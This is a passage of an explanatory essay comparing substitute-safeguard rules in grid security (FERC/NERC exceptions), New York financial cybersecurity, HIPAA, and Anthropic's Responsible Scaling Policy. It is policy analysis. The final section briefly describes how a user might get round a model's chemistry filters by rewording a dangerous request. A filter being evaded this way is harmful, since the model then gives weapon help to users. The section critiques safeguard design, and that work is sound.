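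One commenter, identified in the order as Mr. Brown, predicted that utilities would keep accepting risks but stop writing them down. Any strict rule creates that danger. FERC responded by giving utilities a legitimate way to report equipment that couldn't comply, although a utility that expected a refusal would still have had a reason not to report it.

### The conditions for an exception

NERC's original guidance treated technical feasibility as a "can/cannot" engineering question about the equipment a utility already owned, and no utility had to replace anything to comply. NERC explained that the designers of substation and power plant equipment had put operation ahead of everything else, including security. Duke Energy and an association of rural electric cooperatives warned that replacing this equipment quickly would raise customers' bills and could overwhelm suppliers.

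FERC largely accepted this, but not the idea that a utility would never have to replace anything. It said a utility should replace equipment that was near the end of its life or that the utility could not adequately protect. FERC also refused to extend exceptions to future equipment. It assumed every utility would eventually comply in full as it upgraded or replaced old devices.

A company called Teltone doubted the problem was as hard as utilities claimed. It said utilities could already add two-factor authentication and access logs to old devices without replacing them or taking them offline. FERC declined to judge particular products, but said high standards might encourage companies to develop technical solutions.

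For each exception, FERC told NERC to require a mitigation plan that achieved "a comparable level of security" to the original rule. The utility would also need a remediation plan, with a timeline for ending the exception. FERC expected most plans to include a completion date, but allowed a utility to explain why it couldn't give one. For example, some sites might never have room for the six-sided physical barrier that the rules required around certain equipment.

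A senior manager at the utility had to approve both plans. The most controversial condition was that somebody outside the utility also had to approve the exception. Utilities argued that NERC and its regional bodies lacked the expertise to judge thousands of unusual devices and that waiting for approval would delay security work. They also feared leaks, since a list of equipment that can't meet the security rules would be very useful to an attacker.

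FERC had proposed that regional bodies approve exceptions in advance, but it dropped that requirement in response to these objections. Utilities would instead notify the regional body, and auditors would decide during a site visit whether the exception was necessary and the protection adequate. Companies with the most exceptions would be audited first. NERC would report to FERC each year on how often utilities used exceptions, why, and how they were protecting the equipment.

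Like the card industry, FERC wanted utilities to document the constraint and provide similar protection, but it also asked for a plan to end each exception. It insisted on the word "exception" rather than "exemption" because the utility took on a different obligation instead of owing nothing.

### From request to withdrawal

NERC's *Appendix 4D to the Rules of Procedure* (2016) contains the detailed procedure, which FERC approved in January 2010. Despite FERC's change of mind in 2008, utilities ultimately had to submit each exception for approval.

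Suppose a utility has 200 old relays that can't limit failed login attempts or generate an alert after too many of them. The CIP-007 standard requires the utility to do one or the other where technically feasible.

The utility submits a request through Align, an online system that NERC shares with its six regional bodies, according to *Technical Feasibility Exceptions* by the Midwest Reliability Organization (MRO), one of those bodies. The request must give a reason. The utility can argue that compliance is impossible on the existing equipment, unworkable in operation, unsafe, in conflict with another law, or harmful to the grid's reliability. It can also argue that it can't comply by the deadline, or that the cost exceeds the benefit to reliability. For the relays, the reason is that they lack the function.

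The utility also has to describe what it will do instead. It might put the relays on an isolated network that staff can reach only through a separate computer, and set that computer to lock out anyone who enters five wrong passwords. An attacker could still make unlimited guesses by plugging a laptop directly into a relay, so the utility would also need good locks and an alarm on the building.

The regional body then approves or rejects the request. FERC decided in 2008 that a utility could rely on an exception while awaiting a ruling, so that a slow review would not by itself put the utility in violation. The procedure also provides for hearings and appeals. NERC (2013), a petition to revise the procedure, covers these among other parts.

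An exception can have an expiry date but doesn't need one. If the utility later adds 20 relays of the same type, it has to file a Material Change Report and get the regional body's approval again, even if it protects the new relays the same way.

Auditors interview the utility's experts and sample its evidence to check whether it is maintaining the substitute measures. They don't test the relays against the original password rule. The exception ends when the utility replaces the relays with models that can comply and notifies the regional body.

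### How utilities have used exceptions

NERC's *2024 Annual Report on Wide-Area Analysis of Technical Feasibility Exceptions* (2024) covers the year to 30 June 2024 and includes some earlier figures for comparison. In the table below, the 2022 figure for approvals is calculated from NERC's percentages.

| Year to 30 June | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies with approved exceptions | 95 | 95 | 94 |
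| New and amended exceptions approved during the year | 81 | 62 | 78 |
| Devices and systems covered | 10,859 | 10,500 | 11,051 |

In 2024, 1,725 US companies had to follow the CIP standards, but only 270 had systems important enough to be eligible for exceptions. About a third of those 270 had at least one exception. NERC's 2025 report again described the number of companies using exceptions as stable.

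There were 329 exceptions in force in mid-2024, the same number as a year earlier, even though 44 ended during the year and regional bodies approved only 31 new ones. The number of exceptions is a poor guide to how much equipment they cover. In Texas, three companies held five exceptions that covered 84% of the region's nearly 2,000 exempted devices.

Passwords and logins cause most of the trouble. CIP-007 accounts for all but 12 of the 329 exceptions:

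| What CIP-007 requires where technically feasible | Exceptions in force |
|---|---|
| Limit failed login attempts, or send an alert after too many | 140 |
| Change passwords at least every 15 months | 68 |
| Keep security logs for 90 days | 52 |
| Make users prove their identity before they log in | 30 |
| Switch off network ports that nobody needs | 27 |

Utilities justified 294 of the exceptions by saying that compliance was not technically possible. Another 29 were for measures that would not work in operation, and only three were for excessive cost. These figures understate the role of cost. Whether compliance is possible depends on the equipment a utility already has, and many utilities could presumably buy relays that lock out attackers if they were willing to pay for them.

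NERC says utilities protect the equipment with measures such as extra physical security, isolated networks, stricter firewall rules and closer monitoring, but it also says most of these measures consist of complying with other CIP requirements. A PCI DSS assessor would be suspicious of that, because a compensating control has to go "above and beyond" what the standard already requires. If a utility had to isolate its relays anyway, the isolation still helps, but the relays are less secure than they would be with both isolation and a limit on wrong password attempts.

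The regional bodies rejected seven requests in 2024, two for new exceptions and five for changes to existing ones. Three had the wrong number of devices, and two were for equipment that turned out not to need an exception. One went to the wrong regional body, and a reviewer rejected the other by accident, so no request failed because the substitute safeguard was too weak.

The outright rejections that year did little except correct paperwork. This doesn't prove that the reviewers were lenient, because utilities may have learned what reviewers expect or strengthened their plans during informal discussions before a decision.

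NERC also concluded that the exceptions had not harmed the grid's reliability and that security was comparable to that under full compliance. It based this on reports from a task force of its own staff and experts from the regional bodies. These people run the program and have seen far more of the evidence than any outsider, but they gave no test results or comparison of attacks on exempted and ordinary equipment.

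In 2008 FERC expected that remediation plans would normally have a completion date, but the vast majority of exceptions have no expiry date. Most of the exceptions that ended in 2024 did so because the utility replaced its equipment. If utilities kept ending 44 exceptions a year, the existing ones would be gone in seven or eight years, but utilities are still requesting new ones.

### The plan to let utilities decide for themselves

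In July 2024, NERC asked FERC to approve 11 revised CIP standards. Their main purpose was to accommodate virtualization, in which software lets one physical machine act as several computers. They also replaced "where technically feasible" with "per system capability" in nine requirements, and added the new phrase to six that had previously allowed no such exception.

NERC explained that a utility could use the phrase if it could show that a system could not do what the rule required. Its example was a "black box" device with few settings that anyone can change. The utility would no longer need to request permission. It would choose an equally effective alternative, document the device's limits, and show the evidence to auditors when they asked.

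FERC supported the move to virtualization but worried about the new phrase. In a September 2025 proposal, it said that utilities could grant themselves exceptions with "marginal oversight" and without having to adopt a substitute safeguard. Neither FERC nor NERC would know how many exceptions existed or why, apart from those that auditors happened to find. FERC asked for comments on how well the existing program worked, what the new phrase should allow, and whether a simpler process could still give regulators enough oversight.

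### Paperwork and visibility

Seven organizations responded, and FERC (2026) summarizes their arguments in its final decision, Order 919. The utilities' main complaint was that they had to seek approval repeatedly for the same thing. The Edison Electric Institute and a Midwestern industry group gave the example of a panel that controls a door lock. If a utility secures a new room and installs a panel of a type that already has an exception, it needs approval again, although neither the risk nor the protection has changed. MISO, which runs the grid across much of the central United States, complained that the process was long and had many steps.

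According to NERC, most of the 55 amendments that utilities submitted in 2024 only adjusted the number of devices, often because the utility had replaced some of them. Approving a smaller number of old relays seems unlikely to have made the grid safer. Utilities said that waiting for approval could also delay security improvements.

They were less convincing about what would happen without the approval process. NERC expected the number of exceptions to stay about the same, and MISO thought virtualization would reduce the need for them. The Edison Electric Institute expected utilities to need more exceptions, because devices such as protective relays would not be able to meet the rules as they became stricter. Without reports from utilities, it would take years to find out which prediction was right.

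The utilities and NERC said regulators could learn what they needed from audits and spot checks. FERC disagreed, because it might not learn soon enough from audits how many exceptions utilities were using, for which rules, and with what protection. It was particularly concerned about the six requirements that had never allowed exceptions before, since nobody had experience of how utilities would use exceptions to those requirements.

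FERC also noticed that NERC's promise that utilities would always provide an alternative appeared only in its petition and comments, not in the standards. If a rule requires a utility to limit incorrect password attempts "per system capability", and the utility's relays have no such capability, the utility could easily conclude that it doesn't have to do anything.

### What FERC decided in March 2026

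FERC approved all 11 standards, including the new phrase, on 19 March 2026. It agreed that the old process needed streamlining and did not ask for a new approval process, but it told NERC to create a three-part program.

NERC has to write clear criteria that cover when a utility can use the phrase, what it must document, and its duty to provide alternative protection. Utilities have to report each exception to NERC or a regional body, stating the rule, the reason and the alternative. They can give less detail about exceptions carried over from the old system, which regulators already understand fairly well. NERC also has to send FERC an annual report with anonymous totals, the rules involved, and the types of equipment and protection.

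FERC said it was not adopting any commenter's proposal, but the result is close to what Portland General Electric suggested. The utility had offered to report the number of exceptions and the reasons for them, as long as it didn't have to wait for permission. The result is also close to FERC's own 2008 plan, under which utilities would notify regional bodies and auditors would do the detailed examination.

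Two important things have changed since 2008. FERC now accepts that some emerging technologies will also need exceptions, whereas it once expected the problem to fade as utilities replaced old equipment. And none of the three parts now includes a plan to end each exception. Few exceptions had an expiry date anyway, so this may change little in practice, but a utility will have one less reason to ask whether it could replace the relays.

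The new standards will probably become mandatory on 1 July 2028, because that is the start of the first quarter that begins at least two years after the order took effect on 26 May 2026. Utilities can adopt them as early as late November 2026, and FERC told NERC to have the program ready by then. The first annual report is due a year after the standards become mandatory, so FERC may not receive one until mid-2029. After the first three reports, FERC is willing to reconsider how often it needs them.

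The reports should show whether exceptions are becoming more common and which rules cause the most trouble. They will be less useful for judging whether a particular substitute works. NERC found that the descriptions utilities entered in Align often contained less detail than the evidence behind them, and in 2024 its staff and the regional bodies were increasingly asking to see that evidence. Under the new system, a utility could wrongly report that its relays are on an isolated network, and nobody outside the company might check until the next audit.

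## Substitutes an organization approves for itself: New York finance and US health data

US power companies will soon decide for themselves when their equipment can't meet a security rule, but they will have to report each case to a regulator. Two older rules require less. They let financial firms in New York, and hospitals and medical practices across the United States, approve some of their own substitutes and keep the paperwork on file. A regulator usually reads it only during an examination or after a breach.

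### What a New York security chief can sign

The New York State Department of Financial Services (NYDFS) supervises the banks, insurers, mortgage lenders and money transmitters that it licenses. Its cybersecurity regulation, 23 NYCRR Part 500, took effect in March 2017. It requires firms to use multi-factor authentication (MFA), a login that needs two different kinds of proof, such as a password and a token. Data Protection Report's *NY DFS's New MFA Guidance* (2026) explains that two passwords would not count, because both are things the user knows.

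Under NYDFS's *Second Amendment to 23 NYCRR 500* (2023), a firm's chief information security officer (CISO), who runs its security program, may approve in writing "reasonably equivalent or more secure compensating controls". The firm must review them at least once a year.

Suppose a regional insurer keeps its claims on a system from the 1990s that accepts only a user name and a password. Clerks can use it only at 12 terminals in a room that opens with a personal badge, and a security officer compares the door records with the logins every evening. A thief who tricked a clerk into revealing a password would still have to get into the room. The CISO could reasonably approve this arrangement in writing, although a dishonest clerk could log in with a colleague's password while both were in the room, and the evening check would show nothing unusual.

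The login clause doesn't require an organization to have a constraint that prevents it from using MFA. The insurer could use the badge-controlled room even if its system supported MFA, as long as the room was about as secure. In that respect the clause is more like the customized approach in PCI DSS than a compensating control, but it doesn't require a risk analysis, a controls matrix or an assessor to design tests.

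Under the encryption clause, by contrast, a firm may leave stored customer data unencrypted only if encryption is "infeasible", a word the regulation doesn't define. The substitute must be "effective", but the regulation doesn't require it to match encryption. The CISO must approve it in writing and, at least once a year, review both the substitute and whether encryption has become feasible. The feasibility review is useful because the original reason for not encrypting may no longer hold, and PCI DSS has no direct equivalent.

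In both cases the person who approves the substitute is also responsible for the firm's security program. Unlike a PCI DSS assessor, a New York CISO can design a substitute, approve it and review it the following year. The CISO may work for an outside provider, but the firm remains responsible for compliance. The main restraint is that a named person signs the decision and will have to explain it if the substitute fails.

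### What the 2023 amendment narrowed

NYDFS originally meant substitutes for encryption to be temporary. Its 2016 draft gave firms one year to start encrypting data sent over networks and five years to start encrypting stored data, with compensating controls allowed only in the meantime, according to Schulte Roth & Zabel's *NYDFS Revises Its Proposed Cybersecurity Regulation for Financial Services Companies* (2017). After industry comments, the department removed both deadlines and let firms use substitutes indefinitely, subject to the CISO's yearly review. It also made many requirements depend on each firm's own risk assessment, but stressed that this did not allow firms to decide by cost-benefit analysis.

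Under the 2023 amendment, a CISO can still approve an alternative to encryption for stored customer data, but no longer for data sent over an outside network, which firms must now encrypt. The distinction makes sense because common software now encrypts data in transit with little effort, while old databases are still hard to encrypt.

The amendment made the conditions for a login substitute stricter but gave firms more occasions to use one. The original regulation required MFA only when someone connected to a firm's internal network from outside, and it did not require a yearly review of login substitutes. Since 1 November 2025, most firms have had to use MFA for anyone who accesses any of their information systems, even from inside the office. InsureReinsure (2026) warns that this may be hard for point-of-sale and other terminals. The insurer's claims room would not have needed a substitute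 in 2020, because nobody could reach it from outside, but it needs one now.

The amendment also added substitutes for the largest companies. They must centralize their security logs and install software that monitors individual computers for suspicious activity, unless the CISO approves an equivalent in writing. They must also block commonly used passwords. If that is infeasible, the CISO can approve a substitute but must renew the approval every year.

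A firm without a CISO can't use a substitute for MFA. This mostly affects small firms, such as those with fewer than 20 employees and contractors, which don't have to appoint a CISO and must use MFA only for remote access and some privileged accounts. According to Greenberg Traurig's *NYDFS Final Cybersecurity Rules* (2025), NYDFS reasoned that firms with fairly common systems should be able to turn on MFA everywhere, while those with complicated systems would benefit from having a CISO. In the card industry, by contrast, the smallest merchants can approve their own substitutes in a questionnaire.

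### How the department finds out

Every April, a firm must either certify that it materially complied with the regulation during the previous year or acknowledge that it did not. The CISO and the highest-ranking executive must sign. A firm that acknowledges noncompliance must identify the sections it failed to meet and either state when it will comply with them or confirm that it already does. The original regulation provided only for a certificate of compliance, and the amendment added the acknowledgment.

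A firm with a valid substitute can certify compliance, and the regulation doesn't require it to list its substitutes. It must keep supporting records for five years in case the department asks for them. NYDFS therefore has no running count of login substitutes, unlike the power-grid regulators, which have totals of exceptions and devices.

The largest companies must also arrange independent audits of their security programs. Employees may do the audits if they are free to reach their own conclusions. An auditor could test the insurer's claims room much as a card assessor would, but the regulation bases the audit's scope on the company's risk assessment and doesn't specifically require an audit of substitutes.

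NYDFS examiners often look at how reasonable the decision was and how well the firm documented it, according to Data Protection Report. A substitute may be reasonable while a firm is combining its systems with those of a company it has just bought, but not a year later. Suppose the insurer buys a smaller rival whose staff log in with passwords alone. The CISO might accept a short list of approved computers and close monitoring for a few months. If the same arrangement is still in place after two annual reviews, an examiner could fairly question whether those reviews properly reassessed it.

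### Firms that had neither the safeguard nor a substitute

Mayer Brown (2026) notes that MFA violations have been among the most common charges in the department's cybersecurity cases. In the best-known orders, the firms had no approved substitute for MFA, and three of them had certified that they complied.

National Securities Corporation, which sold life insurance and annuities, agreed in April 2021 to pay $3 million. NYDFS found four breaches between 2018 and 2020 in which intruders got into the email accounts of employees and contractors who handled sensitive customer data. The company had neither MFA nor an equivalent approved by its CISO, according to Business Insurance's *Financial firm National Securities Corp will pay $3 million for exposing data* (2021). It did not protect all its email users with one or the other until August 2020, more than two years after the March 2018 deadline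 for MFA.

The company discovered one of the breaches in September 2019, when a human resources employee received an email asking to change a colleague's direct deposit. The employee called the colleague and learned that the request was false, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *NYDFS Settles with National Securities Corp. for $3M* (2021). The call was a good safeguard against payroll fraud, but it could not have replaced MFA, because the intruder was already in the colleague's mailbox and the company had to notify customers whose data was there.

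National Securities had certified that it complied with the regulation in 2018. NYDFS called the certification false because the company lacked MFA and had failed to report a breach from April of that year. The company had also failed to report a breach from March 2019, according to Akin Gump's *New York Department of Financial Services Issues Millions of Dollars in Penalties*. The department still praised the company's cooperation. The fine was the department's largest published penalty under the regulation at the time.

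In 2018 the regulation required MFA for access to "internal networks from an external network", and NYDFS applied this to email that another company hosted in the cloud. *NYDFS Imposes Heavy Fine and Adopts Expansive View of Multi-Factor Authentication Requirements* (2021), by the law firm BCLP, calls that interpretation "not evident from the plain text". The criticism has some force, since a CISO who believed the rule didn't cover cloud email had no reason to approve a substitute for MFA. The present wording covers any information system, which makes that mistake much less likely.

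A month later, First Unum and Paul Revere, two related life insurers, agreed to pay $1.8 million. The department had investigated two phishing incidents, according to Paul, Weiss' *NYDFS Fines First Unum and Paul Revere Insurance Companies $1.8 Million* (2021). Phishing uses deceptive messages to get passwords or other information, and here the attackers took over several Microsoft email accounts. Both insurers had certified compliance for 2018 although they had not finished introducing MFA and their CISO had not approved an equivalent in writing.

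Healthplex, an insurance agent and adjuster, paid $2 million in August 2025 to settle with the New York Department of Financial Services. It had moved its email to a new Microsoft system in 2021 without requiring MFA for access over the web. An attacker used phishing to get into a mailbox of more than 100,000 emails, which contained personal and health information about tens of thousands of people, according to Steptoe's *Three Key Takeaways from the NY DFS Healthplex Settlement*. The company also had no policy for deleting old data from the email system. The settlement required it to hire an independent auditor to examine its MFA, according to the National Law Review.

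Orders announced in 2026 mostly concern other failings. Hunton's *Delta Dental Agrees to $2.25 Million Settlement with NYDFS* lists keeping data too long, reporting a breach late and having no adequate response plan. In August, a money transmitter paid $250,000 over its risk assessment and software update policies (National Law Review, *NYDFS Secures $250,000 Cybersecurity Settlement with Money Transmitter*). In November, Rocket Mortgage and Nationstar Mortgage agreed to pay $6.75 million over allegations that they reported incidents late and failed to protect customer data (Appel, 2026, *Rocket Mortgage pays $6.75M to NYDFS over alleged cybersecurity lapses*). Part of that case concerned a breach at a company Rocket had acquired (Jarvis, 2026, *Rocket Mortgage Fined $6.7M By NYDFS Over Cyber Lapses*).

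National Securities and First Unum skipped the CISO's approval, so these orders don't prove that CISOs approve bad substitutes. Their cases suggest that a self-approval clause does little for a firm that hasn't noticed, or hasn't admitted, that it is missing a safeguard. An outside assessor working through a list of systems might have found the unprotected email before an attacker did.

The orders contain very little about firms that did use the clause. Their substitutes may work well, or they may be weak but the department prefers to charge firms with a missing signature, which is easier to prove than a poor judgment about what is "reasonably equivalent". There is no press release when a firm's substitute satisfies an examiner, so there would be almost no public record of lawful substitutes even if there were many.

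### Addressable safeguards in health care

The main US rule on protecting electronic health records is the Security Rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA). The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published it in 2003, and most organizations had to comply by April 2005. It covers health care providers that bill electronically, health plans, and the companies that handle patient data for them.

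Some safeguards in the Security Rule are "required", such as analyzing the risks to patient data and giving each user a unique name or number. Others, including encryption in storage and in transit, are "addressable". HHS introduced this category in the final rule to give organizations more flexibility than its 1998 draft had offered.

For each addressable safeguard, an organization must first assess whether the safeguard is "reasonable and appropriate" given the organization's size and technical capabilities, the cost, and how likely and serious the risks are. If it is, the organization must adopt it. If not, the organization must document why and adopt an equivalent alternative, provided the alternative is reasonable and appropriate.

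A dental practice with five laptops and an old X-ray workstation would have to decide separately for each device whether to encrypt it. The laptops leave the building, and their built-in software can encrypt their disks. Encryption costs almost nothing and would protect thousands of patients' data if a laptop were stolen. The practice therefore has to encrypt the laptops, even if it documents that the dentists find encryption annoying.

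The X-ray software stops working when the disk is encrypted, and a new machine would cost $60,000. The practice could record the failed attempt and the price, bolt the workstation to the floor of a locked room, and move each day's images to an encrypted server before deleting them from the workstation. A burglar who removed the machine would get at most one day's images. These measures seem a fair equivalent to encrypting the disk, though the practice would need to check that the deleted images could not be recovered.

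An organization may also adopt neither the safeguard nor an alternative if neither is reasonable and appropriate and it can still meet the broader standard. For instance, a psychotherapist who works alone doesn't need a procedure for deciding which employees may see patient records, but still has to write down the reason for not having one.

HHS has long told organizations that "addressable" does not mean "optional", but the confusion is understandable. The rule lists cost among the factors to consider and allows an organization to adopt neither the specified safeguard nor a substitute. Nobody outside the organization has to approve the decision, and the organization doesn't file a yearly certificate as a New York bank does. It must keep its documentation for six years and review it periodically, but HHS may never ask to see it.

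### Hospitals that ignored their own conclusions

Children's Medical Center of Dallas paid a $3.2 million penalty in 2017. An unencrypted BlackBerry with data on about 3,800 patients had been lost at an airport in 2009, and an unencrypted laptop with data on 2,462 more was stolen from the hospital in 2013. HHS found that the hospital had known about the risk since at least 2007 but kept giving nurses unencrypted devices.

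The hospital protected its laptops by keeping them in a storage area with badge access and a camera at one of its entrances. HHS found this inadequate because the hospital also let in employees who had no authority to see patient data. Even stronger security in the storage area would not have protected a phone at an airport. This is one of the few public cases in which a regulator described something like a substitute for encryption and explained why it fell short.

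Lifespan, a Rhode Island hospital group, paid $1.04 million in 2020 after a thief stole an unencrypted laptop from an employee's car. Data on more than 20,000 people was at risk. According to HHS, Lifespan had already determined that encrypting its laptops was reasonable and appropriate but hadn't followed through. By its own assessment, it had no grounds for using an alternative.

HHS lost its most important encryption case in January 2021, when a federal appeals court threw out a $4.3 million penalty against the M.D. Anderson Cancer Center in Texas. The center had lost two unencrypted USB drives, and a thief had stolen an unencrypted laptop from an employee's home. Together these devices held data on about 35,000 people. The court held that the rule required only "a mechanism" for encryption, and that M.D. Anderson had one because it had an encryption policy and gave employees the tools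 and training to follow it. The rule did not say that the mechanism had to cover every device.

Under that reading, a hospital can satisfy an addressable safeguard with a policy that some employees ignore, and it does not have to justify a substitute for the devices left out. The court also objected that HHS had not penalized other organizations for similar losses.

These cases are a biased sample. An organization must report a breach to HHS if it loses readable patient data, but generally not if a thief takes a properly encrypted laptop without the key. HHS therefore learns about the practice whose bolted-down workstation is stolen, but not about the practices whose workstations are never stolen. The cases show that some hospitals neglected encryption for years, but we can't tell from them how often a documented alternative worked.

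### The proposal to abolish the category

In January 2025, HHS formally proposed to end the distinction between required and addressable safeguards and make all of them mandatory, with a few specified exceptions. The department was concerned that some organizations treated addressable safeguards as optional. It also argued that safeguards such as encryption had become cheap and common enough for nearly everyone to use.

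The evidence that organizations misused the addressable category came largely from HHS's own investigations and audits, and HHS had no count of how many addressable safeguards organizations had skipped or replaced. The closest thing to a measurement comes from its 2016 and 2017 audits, which found that only 14% of the audited health care providers and plans had substantially met their duty to analyze risks. Organizations are supposed to start from that analysis when they decide whether a safeguard is reasonable and appropriate. An organization that hasn't worked out what could happen to its laptops can hardly judge whether a locked cupboard is as good as encryption. But the 14% figure is old, and a poor risk analysis doesn't prove that a particular substitute was bad.

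HHS also pointed out that reports of large breaches roughly doubled between 2018 and 2023, and that the number of people affected grew about elevenfold. This increase is a good reason to want stronger security, but it is weaker evidence against the addressable category in particular, because criminals attacked health care more often in those years. Many got in through stolen passwords or flaws in a supplier's software.

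The proposal would still have allowed some substitutes. A practice could leave a machine unencrypted if the machine couldn't support encryption and the practice had a written plan to move the data to one that could. The proposal also made exceptions for certain medical devices, emergencies, and patients who asked for their records unencrypted after being warned of the risk. Where an exception left data exposed, the organization would generally need compensating controls, approved by its security official and reviewed at least once a year.

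The dental practice's daily routine with the X-ray workstation might hardly change, but the practice could no longer rely on the $60,000 price alone and would need a plan to replace the machine. HHS would still let an organization judge its own substitute. But it would take away most of the organization's freedom to decide when a substitute was allowed, a freedom that HHS thought people had abused.

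The proposal also addressed the reasoning in the M.D. Anderson case. It would require organizations to have their safeguards working throughout their systems, and a written policy would not be enough.

### The industry's objections

HHS estimated that the whole proposal, which included many other changes, would cost about $9 billion in the first year and $6 billion in each of the next four. In February 2025, a coalition of hospital and medical-practice groups, led by an association of health care technology executives, asked President Trump and the new health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., to withdraw it. They argued that the cost would fall hardest on small and rural providers and that the deadlines were unrealistic. Most organizations would have had about eight months to comply after publication of a final rule.

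The groups also said that the proposal conflicted with a January 2021 law that requires HHS to consider an organization's recent security practices when it sets penalties. That law rewards organizations for adopting recognized practices without prescribing particular ones. HHS could require encryption and still reduce the fine of a hospital with a good record, so the two approaches aren't strictly incompatible. But the industry had some reason to complain, because Congress had chosen to encourage these practices and the department moved to require specific safeguards four years later.

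The objection about small practices is stronger for some safeguards than for others. Turning on encryption for five laptops takes an afternoon. Replacing a working X-ray machine because its software is old could use up a small practice's annual equipment budget, and the money might do more for patients elsewhere. A rule that kept the addressable category but excluded laptops and phones from it would have covered most of the enforcement cases at a much lower cost.

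HHS received more than 4,000 comments on the proposal. It kept the proposal on its agenda after the change of administration, and in 2025 it set a nonbinding target of May 2026 for a final rule. Unless a final rule takes effect, the dental practice can still decide for itself whether its locked room is good enough.

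## AI safety rules that allow substitute safeguards: Anthropic's policy and the EU code

Many of the first detailed rules on the safety of advanced AI were company policies. Unlike a dental practice that approves its own locked room under a government rule, a company with such a policy wrote the requirement itself, decided whether it had met it, and approved any substitute. The European Union has since added a code with its own clause on substitutes.

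Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months, according to Anthropic (2026).

These policies tie safeguards to what a model can do. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company tested its models for dangerous abilities, and a model that crossed a set threshold needed stricter safeguards. One threshold, which required AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, was the ability to significantly help someone with a basic science education make and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The ASL-3 deployment standard aimed to stop users from misusing the model. The ASL-3 security standard aimed to stop thieves from copying its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who has the weights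 can run the model without its safeguards. If Anthropic couldn't show that a model was safely below the threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it.

### The interim-measures clause

Section 6.2 of version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 14 May 2025, covered cases where a model needed ASL-3 protections before Anthropic had them ready. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, could approve interim measures. These measures had to provide the "same level of assurance" as the ASL-3 standard and be "faster or simpler to implement".

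Anthropic's examples for deployment were blocking the model's responses, switching to a less capable model for certain subjects, and making automated monitoring more sensitive. Its example for security was keeping the model's weights on an isolated network used only for that purpose.

If no interim measure was good enough, Anthropic promised to withdraw the model and replace it with a weaker one, or to delete the weights if the problem was security. It expected to need these steps rarely. Even with an interim security measure, it had to pause training of equally or more capable models until the full security standard was in place, which gave it a strong reason to meet that standard. PCI DSS has no such restriction, so a shop can expand while its server remains unpatched.

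### The clause against the six card-industry criteria

Suppose a developer finds that its new model could guide a novice through making a nerve agent. Its filters detect dangerous biology questions, but its chemistry filters won't be ready for six weeks. Until then, the developer sends every chemistry question to an older model that can't provide that guidance. This scenario is plausible because Anthropic's first ASL-3 filters covered only biological weapons.

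Anthropic's clause applied whenever the company was "unable to implement" the full safeguards immediately, whatever the reason, and didn't require a documented constraint. A developer that had started work on its chemistry filters too late could use it, although a PCI DSS assessor would call that poor planning. The leniency is partly excusable because a developer can't fully predict a model's abilities before training it.

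The older model meets the *intent* of the requirement, since it also keeps the recipe from the user. The substitute's *rigor* depends on how reliably the system recognizes chemistry questions. If a user can reach the new model by calling the nerve agent a pesticide, the substitute is much less strict than it looks.

On paper, the "same level of assurance" is stricter than a "similar level of defense." But assurance depends on how sure the developer can be that a safeguard works. To show that it met the deployment standard, Anthropic had to map the likely threats, have testers attack the system, plan for quick repairs, and decide in advance what evidence would show that the risk was still acceptable. A measure set up in a few days can't have all that evidence behind it unless it is much easier to test.

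Blunt measures are often easier to test. A developer can more easily check that its new model answers no chemistry questions than that it answers only the harmless ones. The developer gains time by making the model somewhat less useful, and chemistry students get worse answers for six weeks. This seems to be the best argument for the clause. However, a footnote committed Anthropic to choosing, among the options that were safe enough, the one that changed the customer's experience least. That would tend to favor subtler measures, which are harder to test.

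The clause had no equivalent of the *above and beyond* criterion or of the three rules that explain it. A PCI DSS assessor would probably object to more sensitive monitoring alone as a substitute, because Anthropic's ordinary safeguards already included automated detection of misuse. Anthropic could count the monitoring as part of a package with the older model, which is a new safeguard. The isolated network had to meet the ASL-3 standard itself, so it was more a way to apply the full standard to a small area first than a substitute.

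The clause also did not require a written analysis of the *additional risk*. Anthropic promised to reduce interim risk to "acceptable levels", but that is a different test from providing the same level of assurance. The older model might leave a risk that the chief executive considers acceptable but that is higher than the risk with working filters. Anthropic used both phrases in the same section without explaining how they relate.

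Finally, a compensating control has to work *currently and in the future*. Anthropic had to act "promptly", but an interim measure had no expiry date or scheduled review. By contrast, the full ASL-3 safeguards needed reapproval at least once a year. If the developer in the example made its discovery three weeks after releasing the model, prompt action would not address the questions users had already asked.

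The biggest difference from the card industry is that Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer made the decision themselves. They had to share their plan with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that the company consults on its policy, but neither body had to approve it. Nobody outside the company had to test the measure. Anthropic commissioned an outside review about once a year, but it covered only whether the company had followed its procedures. The arrangement is similar to New York's, where a security chief can approve a substitute for multi-factor authentication, except that a state regulator can ask to see the security chief's file.

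### Alternative controls for trusted users

A separate rule in version 2.2 covered people with a good reason to use a less restricted model. For example, biology filters might keep blocking a vaccine laboratory's questions about a virus. Anthropic could share a model with reduced safeguards if it set criteria for who qualified and showed that other controls gave "equivalent levels of assurance". The suggested controls were a combination of vetting, secure access, monitoring, logging, and an incident response plan.

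These controls are closer to the card industry's idea, and Anthropic has used the industry's term. In an October 2024 plan, kept in the policy's version log (Anthropic, 2026), the company wrote that vetting a partner would "act as a compensating control" when the partner needed different safeguards.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes a system through which the company can exempt an organization from some of its filters. The organization must have an established relationship with Anthropic, and Anthropic first checks that it is legitimate, has basic security, and has followed the usage policy in the past. Anthropic continues to monitor how the exempted organization uses the model and can switch the filters back on if it suspects misuse.

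The laboratory has a real constraint, because a filter strict enough to block help with bioweapons will also block some legitimate research. It's harder to show that the replacement is equivalent, because a filter checks each question, while vetting mostly checks the organization that asks. A dishonest researcher at a vetted laboratory, or a thief with that researcher's password, could ask something the filter would have blocked. Monitoring might catch either of them, though perhaps only after the model had answered.

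### Whether Anthropic ever used the interim clause

Anthropic doesn't appear to have reported using the interim clause. Its version log includes much smaller matters, such as a round of tests that the company finished three days late, but no interim measure.

Anthropic first activated ASL-3 in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It had not determined that the model required the stricter protections, but it couldn't rule this out, so it applied them as a precaution. Anthropic said this let it develop and test the protections before it needed them. Because it acted early, it probably had little need for the clause that allows substitute safeguards.

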